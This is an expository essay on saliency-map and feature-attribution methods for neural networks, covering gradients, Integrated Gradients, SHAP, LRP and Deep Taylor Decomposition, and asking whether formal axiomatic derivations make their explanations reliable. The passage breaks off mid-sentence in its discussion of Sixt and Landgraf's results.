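# Does a formal derivation make a saliency explanation reliable?

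## What saliency maps are and where their formulas come from

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each feature of an input, meant to show how important that feature was to one prediction of a machine-learning model. In an image the features are usually pixels, and software draws the scores over the picture as a heatmap. In a sentence the features are words. Researchers also call the scores attributions, or relevance in methods that pass them backwards through a network layer by layer. People want saliency maps because the models that predict best are often too complicated to understand directly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed maps for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They suggested that specialists might use the maps to build trust in the network and to decide borderline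 grades.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the number of methods in the dozens and notes that two methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Only some methods come with a mathematical derivation, and researchers disagree about whether a derivation gives a user any reason to believe the map.

### Networks, class scores and gradients

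A neural network is a function that turns an input, written as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, into one or more output numbers. It consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The most common choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Training adjusts the weights and biases (the network's parameters) until the outputs fit a collection of examples. A saliency method analyzes the trained network without changing its parameters.

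An image classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Saliency methods usually work on the score, since the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the score for "dog" has dropped. Below, $f(x)$ is the single output that the map is meant to explain.

The gradient of $f$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes all of them in one backward pass through the network.

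### From the gradient to the Shapley value

The gradient map for deep image classifiers goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score, and they started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear. Close to one particular image, though, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the gradient. So their map is the absolute value of

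$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

with the largest value over the colour channels standing for the pixel. They expected the highest-scoring pixels to lie on the object, and often enough they did. With no training on object positions, the maps located objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition with an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for a winner that did train on positions.

A slope is not yet a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But suppose the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. Then the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital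 and the second for only 10,000, and the ranking flips. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives the second kind of answer, and the method is called gradient times input:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Both formulas can give badly wrong scores in a nonlinear model. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both formulas give the only feature a score of zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

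Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input with which to compare the explained one. For images they recommend a black picture. IG averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the change in each feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

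For the flat function, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the change in the feature, which is 2, gives a score of 1, equal to the whole change in the output. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the proceeds. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Feature $i$ then receives

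$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!} \, \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr).$$

The formula gives the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Defining $v$ is harder, because a network cannot run with a pixel missing, so someone has to decide how to represent an absent feature. One option is to use its baseline value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. Since the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, they also offer several estimation methods, collectively called SHAP.

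The formulas differ on a product of two features, such as $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. Moving from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(1, 1)$ changes the output by 1.

- The partial derivative for each feature is the value of the other one, which is 1. Gradient times input gives $(1, 1)$, which sums to 2. Each feature gets full credit for an effect that needs both.
- On the straight path both features equal $\alpha$, so each slope runs from 0 to 1 and averages one half. IG gives $(0.5, 0.5)$.
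- With absent features set to zero, whichever feature arrives first changes nothing and the second raises the output by 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, and the Shapley value is also $(0.5, 0.5)$.

IG and the Shapley value sometimes differ. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, at the input $(1, 3)$ with the same baseline, IG assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour IG, concede that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective".

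Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP redistributes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, so that the total relevance stays the same. A rule sets how much relevance each unit receives, typically in proportion to what it contributed to the units above it, and many different rules keep the total constant.

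### Three origins

That freedom bothered Montavon, Bach and colleagues, all co-authors of the LRP paper. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) called the earlier choice of rules "mainly heuristic". Their framework, Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD), derives rules by decomposing the output with a first-order Taylor expansion at each layer, around a reference point that the user or a rule must choose.

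IG and SHAP instead come from axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method should have. Researchers chose the axioms first and then looked for a formula that satisfied them. Sundararajan and colleagues took this approach to IG because they distrusted experiments. If deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest lowers the score, the map may be right, or the network may be reacting to holes it never saw in its training images. They could think of no empirical test that separated a bad method from a bad model or from damage done by the test. Part of the mathematics already existed, because economists used the formula behind IG to divide the cost of a project among the people it serves.

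Guided Backpropagation has no derivation of either kind. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at every ReLU unit that was switched off when the network processed the image. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also block the signal wherever it is negative. They say the result is an "imputed" version of the gradient and not a true one. They justify the method by its pictures, which are sharper than those of earlier techniques. They proposed it for visualising what a network's units respond to, and other researchers later used it as a saliency method. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), for example, analyse it alongside DTD and LRP in *When Explanations Lie*.

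The plain gradient is hard to classify this way. It has a derivation from a Taylor expansion, but the expansion holds only very close to the image, so the derivation covers only very small changes to the pixels.

### The axioms

Six axioms come up repeatedly.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores sum to the model's output minus its output (or average output) at the baseline. |
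| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however their layers are arranged. |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and their values match in the input and in the baseline, they get equal scores. |
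| Dummy | A feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero. |

Completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one feature has changed, that feature must receive the whole difference in output. But completeness alone still permits absurd maps. Montavon and colleagues point out that the scores would sum correctly even if the output were spread evenly over all pixels or assigned entirely to the first one. Linearity can be illustrated with an ensemble, a model that averages the outputs of several others. As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains, a feature's score in the ensemble is the average of its scores in the member models, with the same weights as the outputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) use a related form, in which each feature's score depends only on its own function when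 the model is a sum of one function per feature.

Implementation invariance is the axiom on which methods divide most visibly. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that compute the same function,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

At the input $(3, 1)$ both networks output 1, and IG with a zero baseline gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for each. An LRP rule that divides relevance among the features and assigns none to the constants gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for the first network and $(2, -1)$ for the second. But Ancona and colleagues analysed a version of LRP in which the constants receive a share, and proved that it equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. That version gives $(3, -1)$ for both networks, but these attributions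 no longer sum to the output. SHAP depends only on the model's outputs and satisfies the axiom, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes.

Only methods that integrate the gradient along some path always satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and dummy, according to a theorem that Sundararajan and colleagues take from the economics literature. Among methods that use a single path, only IG also satisfies symmetry. The Shapley value satisfies all five axioms too, but it amounts to averaging over many paths. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem for the Shapley value requires completeness (which they call local accuracy), a score of zero for missing features, and consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before whatever the other features are, its score must not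 fall. All these axioms constrain how scores relate to a function, and none concerns what a user wants to find out.

### Faithful, plausible, reliable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that papers on explanation often conflate. A map is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes, and plausible if it agrees with what a person expects to see. They argue that people cannot check faithfulness by looking, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its prediction would not need the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the real basis for the prediction.

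*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes an experiment with pictures in which every dog appeared in front of the same bamboo forest and every bird in front of the same sky. A model can sort such pictures by background alone. If it does, a map that neatly outlines the dog is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the bamboo, even though that looks wrong. The maps in the experiment did register the background. Compared with a reference that took the background's influence into account, they scored between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. But when participants used such maps to rate models, their ratings of the model with the background flaw varied widely.

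Those participants needed reliability, meaning how often a stated conclusion drawn from a method's maps is true for a given model and question. It is a property of a way of using maps, not of any single map, and researchers can measure it by counting errors. Bilodeau and colleagues formalise it in a similar way, treating the reading of a map as a statistical test with error rates. Jacovi and Goldberg, who expect no method to be faithful everywhere, likewise ask researchers to establish for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use.

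Saliency maps can consistently look sensible and still lead to false conclusions. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) compared many image classifiers by adding noise to the object or to its surroundings, and found large differences in how much they depended on each. But maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a coarse heatmap from a network's late layers, overlapped the object to about the same degree in all of them. It would have been wrong to infer from these maps that the models relied equally on the background.

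Sometimes the cause of a prediction is not in the picture being classified. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier had learned to rely on a red patch planted in its training images, and it labelled a sheep without the patch as a cow. Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. The patch showed up only when the researchers traced the error to the training images.

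## Why a formal derivation might be a reason for trust

If a map can look right and still mislead, users need another reason to trust it, and researchers have often pointed to the mathematics behind the method. In *Explainable AI Methods*, an overview for engineers and data scientists, Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2022) list among LRP's main advantages "its theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". They contrast LRP with purely heuristic techniques because its rules follow from DTD. Wojciech Samek, who co-wrote the overview, also co-wrote the papers that introduced LRP and DTD.

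People argue for both SHAP and IG by citing their theoretical basis. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) calls the uniqueness of Shapley values "strong motivation" to use SHAP on models built from decision trees. A recent medical review, *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), credits SHAP with "consistent and theoretically sound explanations". Sundararajan and colleagues say that IG has "a strong theoretical justification". Part of the appeal is convenience, since someone who accepts the axioms has a reason to use the method without having to understand its formula, as van Batenburg (2025) points out in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*.

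In the same sentence about LRP, Holzinger and colleagues also cite experimental support from a comparison on CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark whose makers know the right answers. But the theoretical argument has some force even without the experiments.

### Judging maps without an answer key

Nobody has a list of the pixels that a network actually used. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) call the evaluation of explanations inherently circular, because anyone able to grade an explanation would not need it. Jacovi and Goldberg gave much the same reason. A strange map may mean that the method failed or that the model does something strange.

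Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a picture of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, and it highlighted the leaf as well as the butterfly. One common test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, so highlighting the leaf lowers IG's score. But the network may well use leaves to recognise butterflies, in which case the test penalises an accurate map.

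The best case in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" for trusting a derived method comes from chemistry. The paper applies IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. The scores were correct, though they looked like a bug in the explanation. The network's design did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so any two atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each type, had to contribute identically. Because they trusted IG, the researchers looked for the cause in the network, but the evidence that the scores were correct came from inspecting the architecture.

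The axioms behind integrated gradients (IG) rule out only errors that violate an axiom, and a bad baseline need not violate any. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" therefore goes too far in concluding that the axiomatic approach rules out errors that come from the method, leaving only those of the data and the network. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. The altered photograph has the near-zero score that the paper recommends for a baseline, but the map may then display traces of the tampering, as the paper warns. IG still satisfies its axioms with this baseline, just as it does with a black one.

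Researchers can sometimes check an explanation against a known answer, because they can build data in which they know what matters, as in CLEVR-XAI. They have no such answer for an arbitrary network trained on ordinary data, which is the case most users have.

A derivation also offers some protection against choosing a method because its pictures are attractive. A designer who adjusts a method until the heatmaps look good is selecting for plausibility, and may never notice that a network relies on the wrong thing. A formula that follows from axioms leaves less to adjust, though the designer may still have to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues accept either a black image or random noise, since neither contains an object, and mention that black may have the advantage of giving cleaner pictures of edges.

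### What axioms catch, and what they let through

Axioms exclude some bad methods without anyone having to look at a heatmap. For example, a function of one feature can use a ReLU unit to rise from 0 to 1 and then stay flat. On the flat part the unit is off, so Guided Backpropagation blocks the signal and gives the feature a score of zero, which violates the sensitivity axiom.

The axiom of consistency rules out a less obvious fault. The Saabas method, which predates SHAP, explains a single prediction of a decision tree by following the input down the tree and crediting each feature with the change in the average output at its split. Suppose a tree outputs 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average output is 20. If the tree splits on fever first, the average for a patient with both symptoms goes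 from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40.

A second model adds 10 to the output for every patient with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first. The average output rises from 25 to 50 after the split on cough, then to 90 after the split on fever, so the Saabas method gives cough 25 and fever 40. This model depends more on cough than the first one did, but cough's score has dropped from 40 to 25. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* describes SHAP as a "strict theoretical improvement" on the Saabas method, and on this point the claim is fair.

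A derivation can also replace a guess with a calculation. LIME, another popular method, makes many copies of an input with some features removed, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results. Someone has to decide how much weight each copy gets, and LIME's designers chose the weights heuristically. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the fitted formula return Shapley values. With $M$ features, a copy that keeps $s$ of them gets the weight

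$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}.$$

For four features, the Shapley kernel gives a weight of 1/4 to each copy of the input that keeps one or three features and 1/8 to each copy that keeps two. Lundberg and Lee argue that with LIME's own weights, the scores lose completeness, consistency or both.

Passing an axiom is much weaker evidence than failing one. A heatmap that spreads the output evenly over all pixels is complete. It also passes a test that requires the scores to add up to the output and never be negative, which Montavon and colleagues call a "formal tool for assessing the correctness" of heatmaps. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) tests common methods against its own four stability axioms and includes randomly generated explanations for comparison. The paper describes as "semantically meaningless" the random explanations' success on the axiom about shifts in the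 data, which they satisfy because their distribution never changes.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, also object from the other side that the usual axioms together demand too much. They prove that, for a smooth model, any method satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy gives each feature the gradient times its change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only small changes in the scores, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. For a linear model the remainder is zero, so all such methods agree. They suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as a tendency to trace edges, may therefore affect every method that obeys the axioms. For deep networks this is only a possibility, because the curvature can be large, which makes the limit loose. IG and gradient times input differ even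 on the product $x_1 x_2$, where IG gives each feature half as much.

### Choosing a method as choosing axioms

Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two methods is correct when they disagree about a prediction. In their view, this amounts to asking which set of axioms one prefers, which turns a dispute that no experiment could resolve into a modelling decision.

Two saliency maps can disagree without either being wrong. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, IG with the baseline $(0, 0)$ gives each feature one half. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, only the second feature changes along the path, so IG gives $(0, 1)$. The model and the prediction are the same, but the first map compares the input with a state in which both features are absent, and the second with a state in which the first feature is already present. Similarly, Sundararajan and colleagues saw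 no objective winner between IG and the Shapley value on $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

On this view, derivations are important because they tell users what they are choosing, and because a theorem about a method holds on every dataset, whereas a benchmark result may not hold on the next one. But the view also limits what a derivation can establish. Sarpong and Commey insist that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Several sets of axioms single out IG, but each fixes in advance the class of methods under consideration. A user who accepts this can say which question a map answers, but still has to ask whether it was the right question.

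Some questions have true answers regardless of which axioms one prefers. For example, a doctor may want to know whether a network would still grade a retina as diseased if the lesion were absent. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, grant that axioms encode meaningful sanity checks, but object that axioms don't define what makes an explanation correct or fit for a purpose. They want researchers to define the problem first, then design a method for it and test whether the method solves it. For someone with a decision to make, that order is safer than starting from axioms and hoping they suit the problem.

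### Assumptions that users can check

A derivation lists at least some of the conditions a method depends on, while a heuristic may depend on conditions that nobody has written down. Sundararajan and colleagues tell developers to check that the IG scores add up to the difference in output between input and baseline, a property called completeness. If they don't, the sum over points on the path is too coarse and needs more steps. The usual number of steps keeps the error within 5%, but a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. A method without completeness would not give users this check.

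Lundberg and Lee also state their simplifying assumptions. One shortcut for estimating the expected output assumes that the features are statistically independent, and a further one assumes that the model is linear. A bank that explains loan decisions can check the independence assumption against its own data, for example by testing whether income and debt are correlated.

Sixt and Landgraf, who criticize DTD, accept that explanation methods must simplify, provided that their designers disclose the assumptions and any violations of them. They write that, in the best case, a method would have a solid theoretical foundation that guarantees something about the correctness of its explanations, but they dispute whether DTD has one.

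### The argument in four premises

To get from "this method has a derivation" to "this map is a sound basis for my conclusion", a user needs four premises:

1. The derivation is valid, and it settles on one output for a given model and input.
2. Its assumptions hold for this network.
3. The software computes the derived quantity.
4. The property that the derivation guarantees is the one that the user's question needs.

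The best-known uniqueness claims for IG and SHAP are both false as first stated, so we can't take the validity of published proofs for granted, even though it may seem the safest of these assumptions.

The claim for IG, that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and dummy, rests on the cost-sharing theorem borrowed from economics. Costs never fall when demand rises, so the theorem covers only functions that never decrease and shares that are never negative. However, a network's output can fall as a feature's value increases. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that this difference allows methods the theorem was meant to exclude, those whose path doubles back on itself.

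Some paths give odd scores for the product $x_1 x_2$. One path starts at $(0, 0)$, goes once around the edge of the unit square, by way of $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and then takes the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The detour adds $-1$ to the first feature's score and $+1$ to the second's, so the final scores are $(-0.5, 1.5)$. They sum to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. An extra axiom that forbids negative scores when the function never decreases between baseline and input restores the uniqueness of the intended class. Symmetry does not single out IG among single-path methods either, since Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that other, less simple ones also satisfy it.

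For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee dropped the symmetry axiom because they believed consistency made it redundant. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample. The three remaining axioms do not single out the Shapley value, since they are also satisfied by a method that always adds the features in the same fixed order and credits each with the change it causes. On the product, this method gives $(0, 1)$, with all the credit going to whichever feature comes last. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley value is the only solution when symmetry is restored.

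Neither repair would matter much to a practitioner, since few people want a path that circles the square or a score that depends on the order of the columns. The errors matter more as a warning against citing theorems without reading them. Lundberg and Lee's paper has been cited more than 29,000 times, by van Batenburg's count.

Even a correct uniqueness theorem determines the explanation only after someone has chosen a baseline or a way to represent absent features. Sixt and Landgraf note that no comparable theorem exists for DTD.

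The other premises can be false even when the mathematics is correct. Montavon and colleagues first derive their rules for a network with a single ReLU layer and no positive biases, and need further approximations to extend them to the deep networks that people use. A program that samples a few hundred subsets of features returns an estimate of the Shapley value, and the theorem does not cover the estimation error. A guarantee that scores sum to the right total does not help someone who wants to know whether a model would make the same diagnosis if a hospital's watermark were removed from the scan.

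### How much a derivation can raise the odds

A derivation may fall short of proof and still count as evidence. Whether it does depends on how often unreliable methods have one too.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Fix one model and one kind of conclusion, and suppose that half of all saliency methods are reliable for that use. Suppose also that 80% of the reliable methods have a derivation, and 40% of the unreliable ones. Out of 100 methods, 40 are reliable and have a derivation, and 20 are unreliable and have one. So the probability that a method with a derivation is reliable is

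$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{40}{60} \approx 67\%,$$

up from 50%. That is a real gain, and a poor basis for a medical decision, because one derived method in three would still be unreliable. The lack of a derivation would count against a method: of the 40 methods without one, only 10 are reliable.

The probability rises only because the two rates, 80% and 40%, differ. If a framework is flexible enough to justify any method, unreliable methods obtain derivations as easily as reliable ones. The two rates are then equal, and even an elegant derivation leaves the probability at 50%.

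This is why it matters how a derivation came about. The designers of IG wrote down properties that some existing methods turned out to lack, so their derivation could count against a method. LRP's theory, DTD, was developed after the method itself. Montavon and colleagues chose root points that gave rules similar to the earlier ones, and other choices in the same paper gave other rules. If, as Sixt and Landgraf argue, root points that vary with the input can justify any map, then a DTD derivation is no evidence that a rule is reliable.

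## Deep Taylor Decomposition: a derivation that allows many different maps

Almost all of DTD's flexibility comes from the choice of root point, the reference point around which the method uses ordinary calculus to expand a function.

### From a Taylor expansion to a relevance score

Montavon and colleagues start with a network whose output $f(x)$ is never negative and is zero when the object it detects is absent. They look for a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input with $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, and expand the network around it:

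$$f(x) = \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p) + \varepsilon.$$

The relevance of pixel $p$ is its term in this sum, which is the gradient at the root times the difference between the pixel's value in the image and its value at the root. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the error of the linear approximation, and the method leaves it out of the map.

In an early version of the paper, Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a building. Their root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. A pixel that is the same in both images always gets a score of zero, so the trees and the sky get no relevance, as intended. They would get none even if the network's output depended on them.

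The paper calls the root point the "one free variable" of the approach and recommends a root that removes the object while changing little else, such as the nearest one. In deep networks, the search for a root is slow and may fail, and the nearest root often looks identical to the original image, so the difference between them shows a viewer nothing. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter by Samek, Arras and colleagues, including several of LRP's developers, adds that gradients in deep networks are noisy and that some functions have no useful linear part. For instance, the product $x_1 x_2$ has a gradient of zero at the root $(0, 0)$, so the expansion gives both features a score of zero and leaves the entire output in $\varepsilon$.

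DTD therefore expands the network one neuron at a time. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to the output. For each neuron $j$, the method treats its relevance $R_j$ as a function of the activations $a_i$ in the layer below, chooses a root point $\tilde{a}^{(j)}$ for that neuron, and passes the terms of the expansion down. A neuron in the lower layer adds up what it receives:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left.\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\tilde{a}^{(j)}} \bigl(a_i - \tilde{a}_i^{(j)}\bigr).$$

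The procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels. If every expansion is exact and the relevance being expanded is zero at every root, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

The workshop paper *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* describes how the method was developed. The method starts from a decomposition that the paper presents as correct for very simple models, such as a single neuron, and extends it to more complex models with as little change as possible. But the choice of root point matters even for a single neuron.

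### One neuron, many maps

Take a neuron with weights $(2, -1)$ and no bias, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$. At the input $(1, 1)$ its output is 1. To find a root, start at the input and move in some direction $v$ until the output reaches zero. As Sixt and Landgraf show, input $i$ then receives the share

$$\frac{w_i v_i}{\sum_k w_k v_k}$$

of the neuron's relevance. Each direction gives a different rule, and four of them are in common use.

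| Rule | Direction $v$ | Root point | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $(2, -1)$ | $(0.6, 1.2)$ | $(0.8, 0.2)$ |
| z+ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.5, 1)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Gamma, with $\gamma = 1$ | $(2, 1)$ | $(1/3, 2/3)$ | $(4/3, -1/3)$ |
| LRP-0 | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(2, -1)$ |

The $w^2$ rule uses the nearest root, which makes the shares proportional to the squared weights. The z+ rule finds a root by changing only the inputs with positive weights. LRP-0 puts the root at zero, which here gives gradient times input. The gamma rule emphasizes positive contributions, and it moves from LRP-0 towards z+ as $\gamma$ grows from zero.

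The neuron's output is zero at all four roots, and all four maps sum to 1. The neuron is linear between the input and each root, so all four expansions are exact. Yet the $w^2$ rule assigns the second input a small positive relevance, z+ assigns it zero, and LRP-0 assigns it a negative relevance as strong as its weight allows.

Each map is correct relative to its own root. The second input has a negative weight, so it raises the output relative to $(0.6, 1.2)$, where its value is higher, and lowers the output relative to $(0, 0)$, where its value is lower. The calculus is valid for either root and gives no reason to prefer one.

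Every point of the form $(s, 2s)$ is a root, not just these four, and the relevance is then $(2 - 2s,\ 2s - 1)$, which sums to 1 for any $s$. At $s = 1$ the root is $(1, 2)$ and the second input gets all the credit, even though raising it can only lower the output. Montavon and colleagues also require that scores never be negative. This limits $s$ to values between 0.5 and 1, but still permits every division of credit from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$.

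Montavon and colleagues choose among rules based on the values that a layer's inputs can take. They recommend the $w^2$ rule when the inputs can be any number and the z+ rule when they cannot be negative, as in a layer that follows ReLU units. They don't use the nearest root in the second case because it might have negative coordinates. In the example, the nearest root is $(0.6, 1.2)$, which has no negative coordinates, but the z+ rule still picks a different root.

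The paper derives another rule for pixels, which have a smallest and a largest possible value. This rule searches for a root on the line between the input and the corner of the allowed range where inputs with positive weights take their lowest value and inputs with negative weights take their highest. For the same example neuron and the same input, the rule gives $(2/3, 1/3)$ if both inputs can range from 0 to 2, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ if they can range from 0 to 3.

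Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to pick the root points. In a comparison of methods, Montavon and colleagues credit the fast version of DTD with a "unique solution", which is true once someone has chosen a rule for every layer. But the first premise of the argument for trust was that the derivation itself determines a single output, and it doesn't do that even for one neuron.

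### The shortcut for deep networks

In the single-neuron example the neuron's relevance is simply its output, so its dependence on the inputs is known. Deeper in a network, a neuron's relevance also depends on everything above it, and nobody has a formula for that dependence that is simple enough to expand. Montavon and colleagues offer two solutions. One trains a small extra model for each neuron to predict its relevance from the activations below. The other, which most people use, needs no training. It assumes that a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a factor $c_j$, and that this factor stays constant while the activations below vary:

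$$R_j = c_j \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Bigr).$$

When $c_j$ is constant, the relevance behaves like the output of an ordinary neuron with rescaled weights. $c_j$ then cancels out of the shares, so every rule from the single-neuron case also applies to deep networks.

For any one input, the equation is trivially true of an active neuron, since its relevance is always some multiple of its activation. The assumption matters only because the method has to follow the relevance all the way to a root. Consider a network whose output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$, with hidden activations $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$. The output is 1, and the z+ rule assigns all of it to the first neuron, so $c_1 = 1/2$. If $a_1$ drops to 1.5, the output and the relevance both drop to 0.5, and the factor becomes $1/3$. At $a_1 = 1$, the relevance is zero. The shortcut keeps the factor at $1/2$, so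 it gives a relevance of 0.5 at that point and places the root at $a_1 = 0$ instead of $a_1 = 1$.

Montavon and colleagues give reasons to expect the factor to vary less in real networks than in the two-neuron example. Part of the factor depends on how a layer pools neighbouring activations, and that part doesn't change when all of those activations grow in proportion or swap values. The rest comes from the layers above and involves a sum over many neurons, so in a wide layer, a change in one small group should have little effect. But neurons in the same layer share their inputs, so moving those inputs to one neuron's root can change many neurons at once.

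The paper also tests the shortcut on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side, with a network trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3. The shortcut and the trained version produced heatmaps of similar quality, which the paper presents as evidence that the approximations hold. This evidence is weak, because similar-looking heatmaps don't show whether the factor stayed constant. The shortcut's scores also summed exactly to the output, but so do the scores in all the conflicting maps in the table above.

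Sixt and Landgraf accept that the factor might be locally constant if the root is close enough to the input. Their main results concern how close it has to be.

### What Sixt and Landgraf proved

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within each piece, called a linear region, the gradient is constant and a first-order Taylor expansion is exact. If the root lies in a different region from the input, the gradient there may be almost unrelated to the gradient at the input, and the theorem doesn't bound the error. The example neuron's region is half the plane, so it is easy to choose a root in the same region as the input. In a deep network the regions can be tiny, because in the worst case their number grows exponentially with depth.

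Montavon and colleagues hoped that splitting the network into layers would make roots easier to find. Sixt and Landgraf prove that this split can't enlarge the area where roots are valid. At every layer, a valid root has to lie in the same linear region as the actual activations, where the regions are those of the entire network above that layer.

Their second result concerns roots that stay fixed while the input changes slightly. In that case the whole recursion collapses to

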